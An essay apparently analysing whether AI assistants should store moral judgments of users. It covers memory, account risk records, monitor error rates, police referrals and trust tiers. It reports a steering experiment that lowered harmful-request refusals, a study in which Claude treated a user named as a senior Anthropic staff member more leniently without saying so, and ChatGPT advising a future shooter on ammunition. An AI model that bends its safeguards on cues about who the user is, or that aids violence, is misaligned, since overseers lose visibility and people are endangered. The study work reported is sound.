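# Should AI systems form persistent judgments about the moral character of individual users?

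## What counts as a persistent judgment of a user's character

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude keep information about their users from one conversation to the next. Most of it concerns work, tastes and plans. A separate question is whether an assistant, or the company that runs it, should also keep conclusions about a user's moral character, such as that the person is dishonest, cruel or trustworthy. The answer depends a good deal on what such a conclusion is and how it differs from other things a company may know about a customer.

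An invented user, Robin, asks an assistant in March, a few weeks after a break-up, how to read a former partner's messages without the partner finding out. The assistant refuses. In June, Robin asks for help scanning a home network, which means running a program that lists every device connected to the router. People do this to find a lost printer or to check whether a neighbour is using their wifi, but somebody could also do it to find an ex's phone. How the assistant treats the June request depends partly on what, if anything, it retains from the March conversation.

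### Four things a system could keep

| Kind of entry | What it would look like for Robin | What would show it to be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event record | "12 March: asked how to read a former partner's messages in secret. Assistant refused." | The log of the conversation |
| Risk estimate | "4% chance of getting into another person's device or account without permission within a year" | What happens to many users with the same figure |
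| Credential | None. Robin offered no proof of identity, job or authorisation | The records of whoever issued it |
| Character judgment | "Controlling and dishonest" | Robin's conduct over years and in many settings |

An event record is a dated note of something a user said or did, with no claim about what kind of person the user is. It can still be wrong. Someone who types "How do I read my ex's messages" may want help understanding the tone of texts their ex sent them, but a careless paraphrase would record the question as a request to spy. Checking the log would correct that mistake, but it wouldn't show whether a housemate was typing.

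A risk estimate is a probability, or a score standing for one, that a user will cause a stated harm within a stated time. One person's later conduct can hardly refute it, since 4% may have been a reasonable figure for Robin whether or not Robin ever touches anybody's phone. The estimates have to be tested on groups. Among a thousand users at 4%, about forty should go on to cause the harm, and if two do, or two hundred, the estimates are bad. A provider will often never find out, because it can't see what happens to the former partner's phone.

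A credential is a checked fact about a user's identity, job or authorisation. A security tester hired to probe an office network could show written permission from its owner, and a call to the owner would reveal whether it was forged. Confirming the permission would not establish whether the tester is kind or honest.

A character judgment is a claim that a person has a lasting moral trait. "Controlling and dishonest" reaches well past March: it covers how Robin treats a sister, a landlord and the next partner, this year and probably in five years. To show it wrong, someone would have to watch Robin across many such situations, including some where lying would pay and nobody would notice. One honest act doesn't do it, any more than one lie proves the opposite. ("Dishonest" is an odd word for Robin anyway. Robin told the assistant exactly what the request was for.)

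Any of these entries is persistent if it outlasts the conversation and can affect how the system treats later requests.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between what a user has stated and what a model infers from it using general knowledge. In the paper's example, Alice asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. She has not described her job, her relationship with her manager or her health, but a model can plausibly guess at all three. The paper's software gives each guess a confidence score, such as 78% for "may feel work pressure while sick". A statement like "78% likely to be dishonest" is still a character judgment rather than a risk estimate, because it names a trait without specifying a harm or a date.

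Turning dated events into a general claim is ordinary engineering. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a user who corrects a date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, after which a system may store "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY" without the dates. Three refused requests could become "user is manipulative" in the same way. Losing the dates matters much more in that case, because a user is less likely to notice and correct a wrong judgment of their character than a wrong date format.

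### Hard cases

Real entries are seldom as easy to classify as the ones in the table. A useful test is whether an entry, if true, would be a reason to distrust the user in a conversation about something else.

The entry "Often lies about being a doctor" is a character judgment, if a narrow one, though it looks like a tally of events. "Lies" is a claim about what the user knew and meant, and "often", in the present tense, describes a habit. The system may only have records that someone on the account claimed to be a doctor on 4 March and 9 April, and that someone claimed to be a first-year nursing student on 2 May. Perhaps those are lies, or perhaps two people share the account, or one of the chats was for a novel. The entry can easily be rewritten as three event records plus a note that nobody has checked a medical licence, which keeps everything an assistant needs in order to be careful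 with a question about drug doses.

"High-risk account" has no moral word in it, and its meaning is less clear. If the file says what the risk is and over what period (payment fraud within ninety days, for example), the phrase is a label for a risk estimate. If the phrase determines what the account can do, it marks a trust tier, meaning a level of access or scrutiny that a provider gives an account because of its credentials, its past conduct or both. Providers do restrict accounts on such grounds. If the phrase does neither, it just gives the user a bad reputation. A moderator or a model that reads it next to Robin's question about the router has to guess at the danger, so "high-risk" ends up meaning "untrustworthy".

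"Prefers blunt answers" describes the person and may hold for years, but it isn't a character judgment because it isn't moral. Much of the psychological material that memory systems collect isn't moral either. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a ChatGPT memory recording a user's fear of failure over career decisions. The research system in *MemBuilder* (2026) uses a prompt to collect the user's "personality traits and characteristics", with a sample entry that begins "Introverted, analytical". *PersonaVLM* (2026) stores personality as five numbers between 1 and 5, one for each of the "Big Five" traits that psychologists use. One of these traits is agreeableness, and a low score on it is close to a moral judgment such as "unkind".

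Some entries cannot be clearly classified. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, the programmer Willison (2025) describes getting ChatGPT to print the profile it held on him. One line rated 30 of the last 121 messages as "good interaction quality" and 9 as "bad". The wording could refer to how well the assistant did, in which case the line counts events and concerns the product. It could also refer to how Willison behaved, which would go some way towards a character judgment.

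### Where a judgment can sit

One place a judgment of a user can persist is the assistant's memory. Chatting does not change the model itself, and each conversation starts from whatever text the software gives it. Memory supplies some of that text in four steps.

1. Write. The software saves a sentence about the user. Claude does this during the chat, as Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains. ChatGPT's newer system, which OpenAI describes in *Dreaming*, runs a background process that goes through many past chats and composes a summary. Users start very little of this: Dash and colleagues examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who had donated their data, and found an explicit request to remember or forget something behind only 4% of them.
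2. Store. The result is mostly plain text. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write the store for a user *u* as a set of statements, M_u = {m₁, …, mₙ}, where one statement might be that the user is vegetarian. Software can revise the set later. ChatGPT's turns a July trip to Singapore from a plan into a past event once July is over.
3. Retrieve. When the user returns, the software either takes the whole set or searches it for statements that seem to bear on the new message.
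4. Place in the prompt. It joins those statements to the new query *q*. In the simplest design the prompt is p = [M_u ‖ q], where the bars mean that one text follows the other, and the model responds to the whole.

So in June, the words "controlling and dishonest" could appear a few lines above Robin's question about a router. In a system that loads every saved note, they would appear even if Robin had asked for a soup recipe.

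What a system remembers about a user depends heavily on the instructions for writing memories. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark of how memory affects the variety of a model's answers, includes a prompt that instructs the model to skip one-off task requests and passing emotions, but to keep implicit traits that it can ground in a verbatim quote. This is sensible for personalisation, since users rarely want to be reminded of an old cover letter. In Robin's case, though, it has a strange effect: the record of the March request would be discarded as a one-off, and only a generalisation drawn from it could be kept.

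Anthropic's rules would probably keep March out of Claude's memory in either form. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude never saves criminal history or anything that violates the company's usage policy. A request to spy on someone very likely violates that policy. The published exclusions do not mention moral traits by name, but users can read, edit and delete what Claude has saved.

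A provider can also keep a score on the account, outside the memory settings, which staff or software consult when they decide what the account may do. Providers look beyond a single chat because, as OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says, a message can look harmless until someone reads it alongside earlier ones.

OpenAI's safety summaries fall somewhere between a memory and an account record. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes them as short, factual notes about earlier signs of danger, kept for a limited time and used only where they bear on a serious safety concern. By design they are close to event records. ChatGPT can draw on their text, but they are not part of personalisation, and according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, switching memory off does not switch off such safety uses. So far they cover suicide, self-harm and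 harm to others, so Robin's March request would probably not produce one unless it came with a threat.

A judgment can also exist only inside the running model, for the length of a conversation. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, looked for such a judgment in three small open models. They had each model read a conversation and answer multiple-choice questions about the user, including whether the user's intent was benign or adversarial. They then compressed the model's hidden state (the numbers it computes while reading) into a list of 128 numbers, and trained the compression so that a second copy of the model could reproduce the answers from that list without the conversation. In one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, editing the list to shift the inferred intent from adversarial towards benign cut refusals of harmful requests from 98%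 to 62%, although the requests were unchanged. Shifting the inferred gender affected refusals no more than random noise did.

A "probe", a simple program that predicts a user's attributes from the hidden state, may only be detecting what the words of the chat already reveal. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined four influential probing studies, one of them on users' demographics, and found that the input text largely explained some of the results. I think the steering experiment is stronger evidence, because the refusals changed even though the words stayed the same.

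The same experiments are relevant to the note "prefers blunt answers". In all three models, the direction from adversarial to benign intent nearly coincided with the direction from a hostile to a conversational manner. Models like these do not distinguish rudeness from malice well, so a stored note about a user's brusque style might unintentionally raise suspicion, though Holmov and colleagues did not test stored notes.

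*User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues) gave Claude an email address and a short memory file naming the user, then sent it borderline requests. Claude Sonnet 5 was 7.3 percentage points less likely to treat the requests as suspicious when the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, than when the user appeared to be an ordinary member of the public. Across the main experiments, the model's visible reasoning mentioned the user's identity in under 1% of trials.

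An internal state of this kind ends with the conversation, so it is not persistent, but stored text can bring it back. Even if the memory holds only the event record from 12 March, the model may form the judgment "adversarial" again when it reads that record in June, before it gets to the router. The model and Robin can at least weigh the date and the fact in the event record, whereas "controlling and dishonest" contains nothing they can check.

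### Four measures of error

Suppose a provider wants to flag users who will get into another person's device or account without permission within a year. Take 1,000 users, with invented numbers:

| | Will do it | Will not do it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System flags them | 15 | 49 | 64 |
| System does not flag them | 5 | 931 | 936 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the population that has the property (20 of 1,000, or 2%). Recall is the share of people with the property whom the system flags (15 of 20, or 75%). The false-positive rate is the share of people without the property whom the system flags (49 of 980, or 5%). Precision is the share of flags that are correct (15 of 64, or about 23%).

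People easily confuse the last two. A 5% false-positive rate sounds as though 95% of the flags were right, when in fact more than three in four are wrong, because the harmless users outnumber the others 49 to 1. The relation is

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

If 200 of the 1,000 were going to do it, the same system would flag 150 of them and 40 of the rest, and its precision would rise to 79% even though the system hadn't improved. Overall accuracy doesn't help much either, because the system in the table is right about 946 people, while one that never flags anybody would be right about 980.

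Calculating any of the four figures requires a correct answer for each user to compare against. For the harm in this example, that answer exists in principle, since each of the 1,000 users either does it within the year or doesn't. For "dishonest", someone first has to create a substitute by counting lies, asking acquaintances, or having raters read the chats, and a precision figure then measures agreement with that substitute.

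## The argument for remembering how a user has behaved

People regularly judge one another's character with no way to confirm they are right, and often with good reason. A pharmacist who has twice caught a customer with a forged prescription will check that customer's next one closely, and most people would think less of a pharmacist who didn't. An assistant that starts every conversation fresh is like a pharmacist who forgets every customer overnight. Anyone it refuses can start a new conversation, leave out the part that gave them away, and try again.

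The argument for lasting judgments of users builds on that comparison. In its strongest form it has six premises:

1. Some harm shows only across conversations, so a system that looks at one chat at a time will miss it.
2. Past conduct reveals lasting dispositions. What a user did in March is evidence of a trait that the user will still have in June, and in conversations about other things.
3. The system can read those dispositions accurately from what people type.
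4. The errors are tolerable and fairly spread: few enough, mild enough, and not concentrated on particular groups of people.
5. Holding the judgment does not wrong the user.
6. Nothing less intrusive works as well.

If all six premises are true, an assistant or its provider should form persistent judgments of users' moral character. If any is false, the argument fails. Premise 1 gives the reason to keep anything at all, and premise 6 gives the reason to keep a verdict on the person instead of a note about what happened. The pharmacist has probably concluded that the customer is a crook, but it isn't obvious that this conclusion adds anything useful to the memory of two forgeries. Premises 2 to 5 raise questions of psychology, measurement, fairness and ethics, but most of what matters about premises 1 and 6 can be tested without settling those questions.

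### Harm that one conversation does not show

A user's harmful purpose can go unnoticed in a single chat for two common reasons. The user can reveal the purpose in one conversation and ask for the means in another, as Robin may have done with the former partner's messages and the router. Or the user can split a harmful task into pieces that each look ordinary.

An earlier conversation can greatly change the odds that a request is meant to cause harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that of 1,000 people who ask how to list the devices on a home network, 2 want to find somebody else's phone without permission. Of 1,000 people who ask the same thing three months after asking how to secretly read an ex's messages, suppose 100 do. The odds have gone from 2:998 to 100:900, which is about 55 times higher. That gives the assistant a reason to ask a question or keep to general advice, but it doesn't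 justify treating a user as a stalker, because nine in ten people in the second group still want something harmless.

OpenAI built its safety summaries, the temporary notes about earlier signs of danger, for cases like this. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to write a summary, how much earlier conversation to consider, and how long ChatGPT should keep using the summary. OpenAI gives no figure for that period. When it has a summary, ChatGPT can try to calm the situation, withhold details, or steer the user towards something safer. OpenAI may later try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

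OpenAI tested the changes by measuring how often the model gave the intended safe response:

| Test | Harm to others | Suicide and self-harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk spread across several conversations | up 52% | up 39% |
| Risk building up within one long conversation | up 16% | up 50% |

The figures for separate conversations come from GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. For harm to others, the gain was much bigger across conversations than within one. This is what one would expect from Premise 1, since a model can already see the earlier messages in its current chat. But for suicide and self-harm, the gain was bigger within one conversation, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

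OpenAI ran these tests internally, on hard cases it wrote to imitate high-risk conversations. The results therefore concern how well ChatGPT uses earlier context when it contains relevant information, not how often it does. OpenAI also gives the percentages without baselines, so "up 52%" could mean a rise in safe responses from 25% to 38%, or from 60% to 91%.

The bigger gap is that OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate. It did check that answers in everyday chats stayed about as good, and found that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. But the summaries have no bearing on most everyday chats. False alarms are most likely to affect people who have a summary on file and are now asking for something innocent, such as someone who talked about suicide in May and wants to know in June how much ibuprofen to take for a toothache. A test on average users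 could easily miss a problem there, so one would want to know how often ChatGPT treats such people as being in danger.

OpenAI also graded the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality, so they were more reliably relevant than accurate. An average of 4.34 could mean that two thirds of the summaries scored 5 and the rest scored 3, or that five in six scored 5 and the rest scored 1. The second case would be much worse, because a later conversation may contain no other record of what the user said.

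### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account without telling the police.

OpenAI does not dispute those facts about the account. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the killings that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. They banned the account but did not refer the case, because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". OpenAI's existing system for recognising banned users who open new accounts missed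 her second account, which the company found only after her name had become public. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police about the banned account (Michigan Public, 2026).

The lawsuits go a good deal further than these admissions. The parents of a critically wounded girl sued in March, according to The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). Families of seven victims sued in California in April, and in September people who were at the school, among them students and teachers, filed thirty more complaints, which Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, described. The government of British Columbia followed later that month. By 19 November there were 41 suits, and McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting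 lawsuits*, reported that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss all of them. The main disputes are these:

| Disputed question | What plaintiffs allege | OpenAI's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How serious were the conversations in June 2025? | OpenAI's own investigators saw a credible threat of gun violence and recommended telling the Canadian police | Reviewers saw no credible and imminent planning |
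| Who decided against a referral? | The team responsible for public relations and policy overruled the investigators | The executive whom the complaints name took no part, and public relations played no role |
| What about the second account? | OpenAI failed to act on it | OpenAI did not know of it until after the shooting |
| Did OpenAI have a duty to warn? | Yes, one like the duty that California places on psychotherapists | No, because neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist |

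OpenAI also argues that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots. British Columbia maintains that a single phone call to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That is also an allegation, since nobody has established what the police would have found or done in June 2025.

The conversations should soon be easier to assess. On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered their release on 8 December, except for passages about explosives and other weapons, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had asked the court to keep all of them sealed.

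The case is less straightforward evidence for premise 1 than it looks. OpenAI's system flagged her first account based on what she had written by June 2025. If the investigators did see a credible threat at that point, the company had enough information and failed in what it did next. Some exchanges may have been alarming even without context. Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources, according to The Canadian Press, reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed and later advised her on improving it.

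The second account supports premise 1 better. A reviewer who knew about the ban in June would have read whatever she typed there differently, but OpenAI had not connected the two accounts. So the case is a fairly good example of a danger that remembering an earlier event could have made clearer. But it is a single case, and it became famous because of how it ended. To estimate how much good a longer memory would do, we would also need to count the users OpenAI banned for similar conversations who then hurt nobody. There are surely many more of them, and with a base rate this low, most flags would be wrong.

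### What providers now report to the police

OpenAI had changed its rules for referrals by the time O'Leary wrote to the minister. Under the new criteria, a user need not have discussed the target, the means and the timing of an attack for the company to call the police. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. She said only that the change was made "several months ago", and Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer when reporters asked for the exact date. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that the minister then wanted OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the police.

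By April, OpenAI had published its general standard, which is to notify the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Automated tools flag an account, trained staff read the flagged material along with any pattern of behaviour over time, and a small share of cases get a deeper investigation using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help OpenAI with difficult cases.

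On 30 October, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported the figure and OpenAI's promise to publish a first Community Safety Report in early 2027. OpenAI chose to make these referrals. They are separate from the 28 emergency requests for user data that governments sent it in the first half of the year, which are listed on its *Trust & transparency* page.

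It's hard to tell whether 200 referrals is a lot. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so the figure comes to about one referral per million users in three months, or fewer. The announcement contained no breakdown, and *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) noted that it offered no baseline either. The figure would be much more informative if we also knew how many referrals the police took seriously, and how many sent an officer to the home of someone who had been venting.

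Anthropic also reports users, and a few of its cases have become public. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts one from August that The San Francisco Standard first reported. On a Friday, a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic went to the San Francisco police the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told the newspaper he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested or charged him.

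About six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and some twenty hours after that she wrote that she had a new gun. According to her arrest report, Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, staff read them, and the company contacted law enforcement. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that deputies arrested her at home and that she faces a second-degree felony charge. The sheriff said she described Claude to investigators as a kind of diary. Anthropic had not confirmed the case when Tech Times UK published *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026).

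In the most recent report, from South Korea, a man in his forties was annoyed with an answer on 24 November and told Claude he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives as freight. Anthropic passed the message and his details to the FBI, which contacted the Korean police. Officers went to his flat on 2 December with a tactical unit standing by. Kim (김, 2026), in *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯*, reported that the officers found no explosives, accepted that there was no danger, and closed the matter on the spot. The man explained that he had been angry and was swearing at the machine for fun.

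Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do without explaining who decides, how quickly, or at what threshold. That seems right, and it matters for any argument about keeping more information about users. But the cases also show something about what a referral needs. The Florida messages are a small instance of premise 1, since the second one, about the gun, is far more worrying to somebody who knows that it came twenty hours after a threat. In South Korea, the police wanted to know whether there were explosives in a particular flat, and they could find out without deciding whether the man who lived there was violent by nature.

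OpenAI's published standard works the same way. An "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" is an estimate of the risk of a stated kind of harm within a very short period. The most drastic thing a provider does to a user, sending the police, therefore does not depend on a character judgment, and it would be odd if deciding how to answer a question about a router did.

### Whether a record of events would do as well

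The main benefits people hope to get from a lasting judgment are spotting escalation, stopping repeat abuse, and sparing honest users from repeated refusals. Premise 6 is true only if at least one of these benefits requires judging the user's character.

Escalation is a change over time, so detecting it depends mostly on knowing when each event happened. A hypothetical user asks in April how to stop thinking about a colleague, in May what time a certain office empties, and in June how to follow a car without the driver noticing. Dated records of these requests would be frightening. A second user makes the same requests in reverse order, starting with the car and ending by asking for help to let go. A system that stored only the judgment "obsessive and dangerous" couldn't tell the two users apart, because that description might fit both.

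OpenAI got its gains of 52% and 39% with notes designed to hold facts about earlier danger. It did not run the same tests with notes about character, so the results don't show which kind of note works better. A defender of premise 6 would need other evidence that notes about character work better than records of events.

Event records can be short, which answers the possible objection that an assistant needs traits as a convenient summary because it can't reread a year of conversations before answering. "Asked about covert tracking on 3 May and 9 June, refused both times" takes up hardly more space than "manipulative, controlling and probably dangerous to former partners".

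To keep a banned user out, a provider has to recognise the person and know about the ban. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI did not recognise a banned user when she used a second account. Writing "violent" in her file would not have helped, because the note would have been attached only to her first account.

OpenAI's newer measures also respond to events. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat that shows signs that a user is fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such endings. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes another measure from the same announcement. When recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more careful with information that somebody could misuse. The first rule requires a count of ended chats and the second requires the dates of earlier chats, and the word "recent" limits how long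 an old conversation can affect a new one.

A record of what a user did also helps when the user appeals a ban, which OpenAI allows. A reviewer can check the log to see whether the user broke a rule, but can't use it to verify a label such as "malicious".

Event records can still do harm. Recognising someone across accounts is intrusive in itself, because the provider must keep identifying information, perhaps a phone number or payment card, after banning them. A provider could reasonably decide that only serious violations justify this. But a character judgment involves the same intrusion, since the provider needs the same information to apply it to a new account.

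Premise 6 is most plausible where the system has no relevant event on file, because a trait can still apply there and an event record can't. Suppose Robin asks in August for help with a letter to a landlord about a deposit. The request from March has no bearing on deposits, but "controlling and dishonest" is a reason to doubt Robin's version of the dispute. This matters because some harm will presumably come from people who have misbehaved only in other ways.

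Whether that reach is a benefit depends on premises 2 and 3. If the March request reveals a disposition that also shows up in dealings with landlords, and the system can detect it, then a provider that records only events loses useful information. If not, the assistant will distrust an honest letter because of an unrelated bad week. Premise 6 therefore can't support the argument independently here, because a character judgment adds value only to the extent that the psychology and measurement behind it are sound.

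Remembering how users have behaved could spare honest ones some of the burden of an AI system's caution. A nurse who asks about dangerous drug doses every week shouldn't have to explain herself each time. The obvious solution for her is a credential, and providers already offer something similar to security workers, who can get fuller access once vetted. A crime novelist who keeps asking about poisons has no licence to show, but a note such as "has been drafting a detective novel here since January" would answer most of the doubts without judging the novelist's morals.

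The case is harder for users with no credential or project, only a long history of ordinary use. Calling them "trustworthy" is shorthand for a record such as "300 conversations, no violations found", and the record is safer to keep, even though the label seems kinder. A clean history shows only that no misuse was detected. Someone who knows that good behaviour earns a general label of trust can also easily build such a history by making harmless requests.

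If an assistant keeps a record of what a user did, it can check whether the user's past good behaviour is relevant to a new request. A hundred conversations about soup are very little evidence of how someone will use a network scanner. Twenty earlier scans of the person's own network, with no complaints, are at least some evidence, and the assistant could reasonably be less cautious about the twenty-first without judging whether the user is a good person.

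## Trust tiers and risk records on accounts

AI companies already trust some accounts more than others. They are most open about this in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need the same skills. Someone who has just fixed a security hole in a web server will often attack the server to test the fix, using much the same commands as an intruder would.

Ines, another invented user, runs the servers of a small hospital. In February 2026 she asks Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, for a program that attacks the hospital's login page through a flaw she believes she has patched. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes how the company's safeguards handle such requests. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, so it came with more monitoring than earlier models.

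### From one request to a ban

OpenAI sorts risky cybersecurity content into three classes. Low-risk dual use is ordinary or educational work that could still help an attacker, and Robin's network scan would probably fall here. High-risk dual use includes complex attack techniques and large-scale scanning that stop short of stealing data or breaking anything. Harmful actions steal data from someone else's systems or damage them. Ines's request is probably high-risk dual use, though a reviewer who doubted that the login page was hers might classify it as a harmful action.

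Her request goes through these stages:

1. The model answers or declines. OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful actions, and to answer high-risk dual-use requests as helpfully as it can without the dangerous details.
2. A topic classifier, which is a small, fast model, checks whether the text is about cybersecurity at all. OpenAI set it to catch at least 90% of such text.
3. If the text is about cybersecurity, a "reasoning monitor" works out which class it belongs to. OpenAI can then block the response or send the request to a less capable model.
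4. The result also feeds a running record of the account's risk, which OpenAI keeps by means of strikes.
5. A flagged session sets off more automated analysis. In certain high-risk cases, a person reviews it too.
6. OpenAI may warn the user, cut off the account's access to advanced cybersecurity capabilities, or suspend or ban the account.

OpenAI calls everything from the strikes onwards "actor-level enforcement", because it responds to an account's history and not just to one message.

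A strike is close to an event record, such as "on 9 February the monitor classed a session as high-risk dual use". The running total of strikes works as a crude risk estimate, but it would be hard to test because OpenAI attaches no probability or period to it. The card also doesn't include how many strikes lead to a restriction or how long a strike counts. OpenAI writes only that thresholds vary between products and will keep changing.

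### How often the monitor is wrong

OpenAI published the reasoning monitor's recall (dangerous items caught) and precision (flags that were right). The last column follows from the precision.

| What the monitor read | Recall | Precision | Wrong flags for each correct one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% | 1.7 |
| Model responses | 88.8% | 24.1% | 3.1 |

So about three in four flags on responses were wrong. OpenAI deliberately made the test hard, so these are not everyday error rates. It included dangerous examples that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, and borderline cases between low-risk and high-risk dual use. Cybersecurity experts labelled every example by hand, but OpenAI admits that experts can disagree about borderline cases, so some of the monitor's "errors" may be defensible.

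Everyday requests are mostly easier to classify, which should reduce false alarms, but dangerous requests are much rarer in everyday use, which lowers precision. The published figures don't show which effect is bigger, so precision on real traffic could be much higher or much lower than 24%.

OpenAI accepts so many false alarms because it wants to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible, even if it sometimes blocks harmless work. This reasoning is quite persuasive for a decision about a single message. A wrong block delays Ines by a few minutes, while a missed attack could shut down somebody else's hospital.

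The argument is weaker for strikes. A wrong block is over once Ines rephrases her request or does the job by hand, but a wrong strike stays on her account and affects what happens next. A monitor tuned for recall is a sensible way to choose which sessions to review, but a poor way to decide who gets a bad record unless the review is good, and OpenAI promises human review only in certain high-risk cases. OpenAI also lists the monitor's limited precision among its remaining risks, because reviewers take longer to find real attackers when false alarms give them many harmless sessions to work through.

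When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, it reported that the combined system caught 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity cases in a new set of difficult examples. It did not report precision alongside this figure, so outsiders can't tell whether false alarms have become rarer.

Waiting for several strikes before acting helps some users much more than others. Suppose OpenAI restricted any account that got three strikes in a month, and each harmless security request independently had a 1% chance of a wrong flag. (Both numbers are invented.) A student who sends five such requests a month would reach three strikes about once in 100,000 months. Ines, who sends 300, would reach three strikes in 58% of months. An attacker who sends five dangerous requests a month, each with a 78% chance of a flag, would reach three strikes in 92% of months.

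The rule distinguishes the attacker from the student almost perfectly, but barely distinguishes the attacker from Ines. Using the share of requests flagged instead of the number would be fairer to her, but her share would probably be high too, because much of her work looks like an attack. Confirming that she works for the hospital might solve this, but more data about her requests won't.

### Restrictions that follow the account

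Some of OpenAI's restrictions have applied to everything an account does. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how this worked in April. OpenAI sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker cybersecurity skills. After repeated flags, it sent all of the account's requests to that model until the user verified their identity or the restriction lapsed.

In June, OpenAI described a milder measure for two of its GPT-5.6 models, an extra automated check that delayed the response to some requests. The trigger could be the request's content or a large number of recent requests about cybersecurity or biology that OpenAI's systems considered potentially risky. In the second case, the checks could run on every request from the account, whatever its topic. OpenAI planned for them to work across products, so a week of testing login pages in Codex could delay a recipe request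 in ChatGPT. Users could retry with a faster but less capable model that skipped the check.

OpenAI stressed that a notice about these checks did not mean it had found a rule violation. The checks were temporary and ended once the account's recent activity no longer met the criteria and the period had run out. But new flags could extend the period, and giving a response a thumbs-down did not end it. Someone like Ines, whose job produces new flags every week, could therefore face the checks for as long as she keeps that job.

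By the end of July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* no longer mentioned checks on a whole account. OpenAI may have dropped them, or it may only have stopped describing them.

OpenAI introduced a stricter measure in September with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The company trained a second, more cautious set of refusals into the model for accounts it has assessed as higher risk. For those accounts, Astra refuses most of the dual-use requests it would normally accept, and the monitoring uses more context. Two people can therefore enter the same prompt and get different answers because of what their accounts did earlier.

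Many people use OpenAI's models through other companies' apps, without an OpenAI account. OpenAI sees the company's account but cannot tell which user sent each request unless the company attaches a "safety identifier", a code unique to each user. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a company that sends no identifiers may temporarily lose access for everyone when suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the company does send them, OpenAI can cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. The restriction lasts seven days, and a company that considers it a mistake can ask support to lift it sooner.

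This is much fairer to the other users, but OpenAI can now build up a record on someone who may not know that the app runs on its models and is unlikely to think of appealing to the company.

### Trust from credentials

When OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, it argued that a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix the code or from a thief who has stolen it. Limits strict enough to stop the thief would also hinder the programmer, so OpenAI's solution is to find out who is asking.

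The program now belongs to a product line called Daybreak, which OpenAI divided into two levels of access in August. At the end of November, according to OpenAI, the tiers were:

| Tier | Who can have it | What it gives them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Anyone | Help with secure code review, threat modelling and patching, with the usual refusals |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models, for work such as malware analysis and checking patches |
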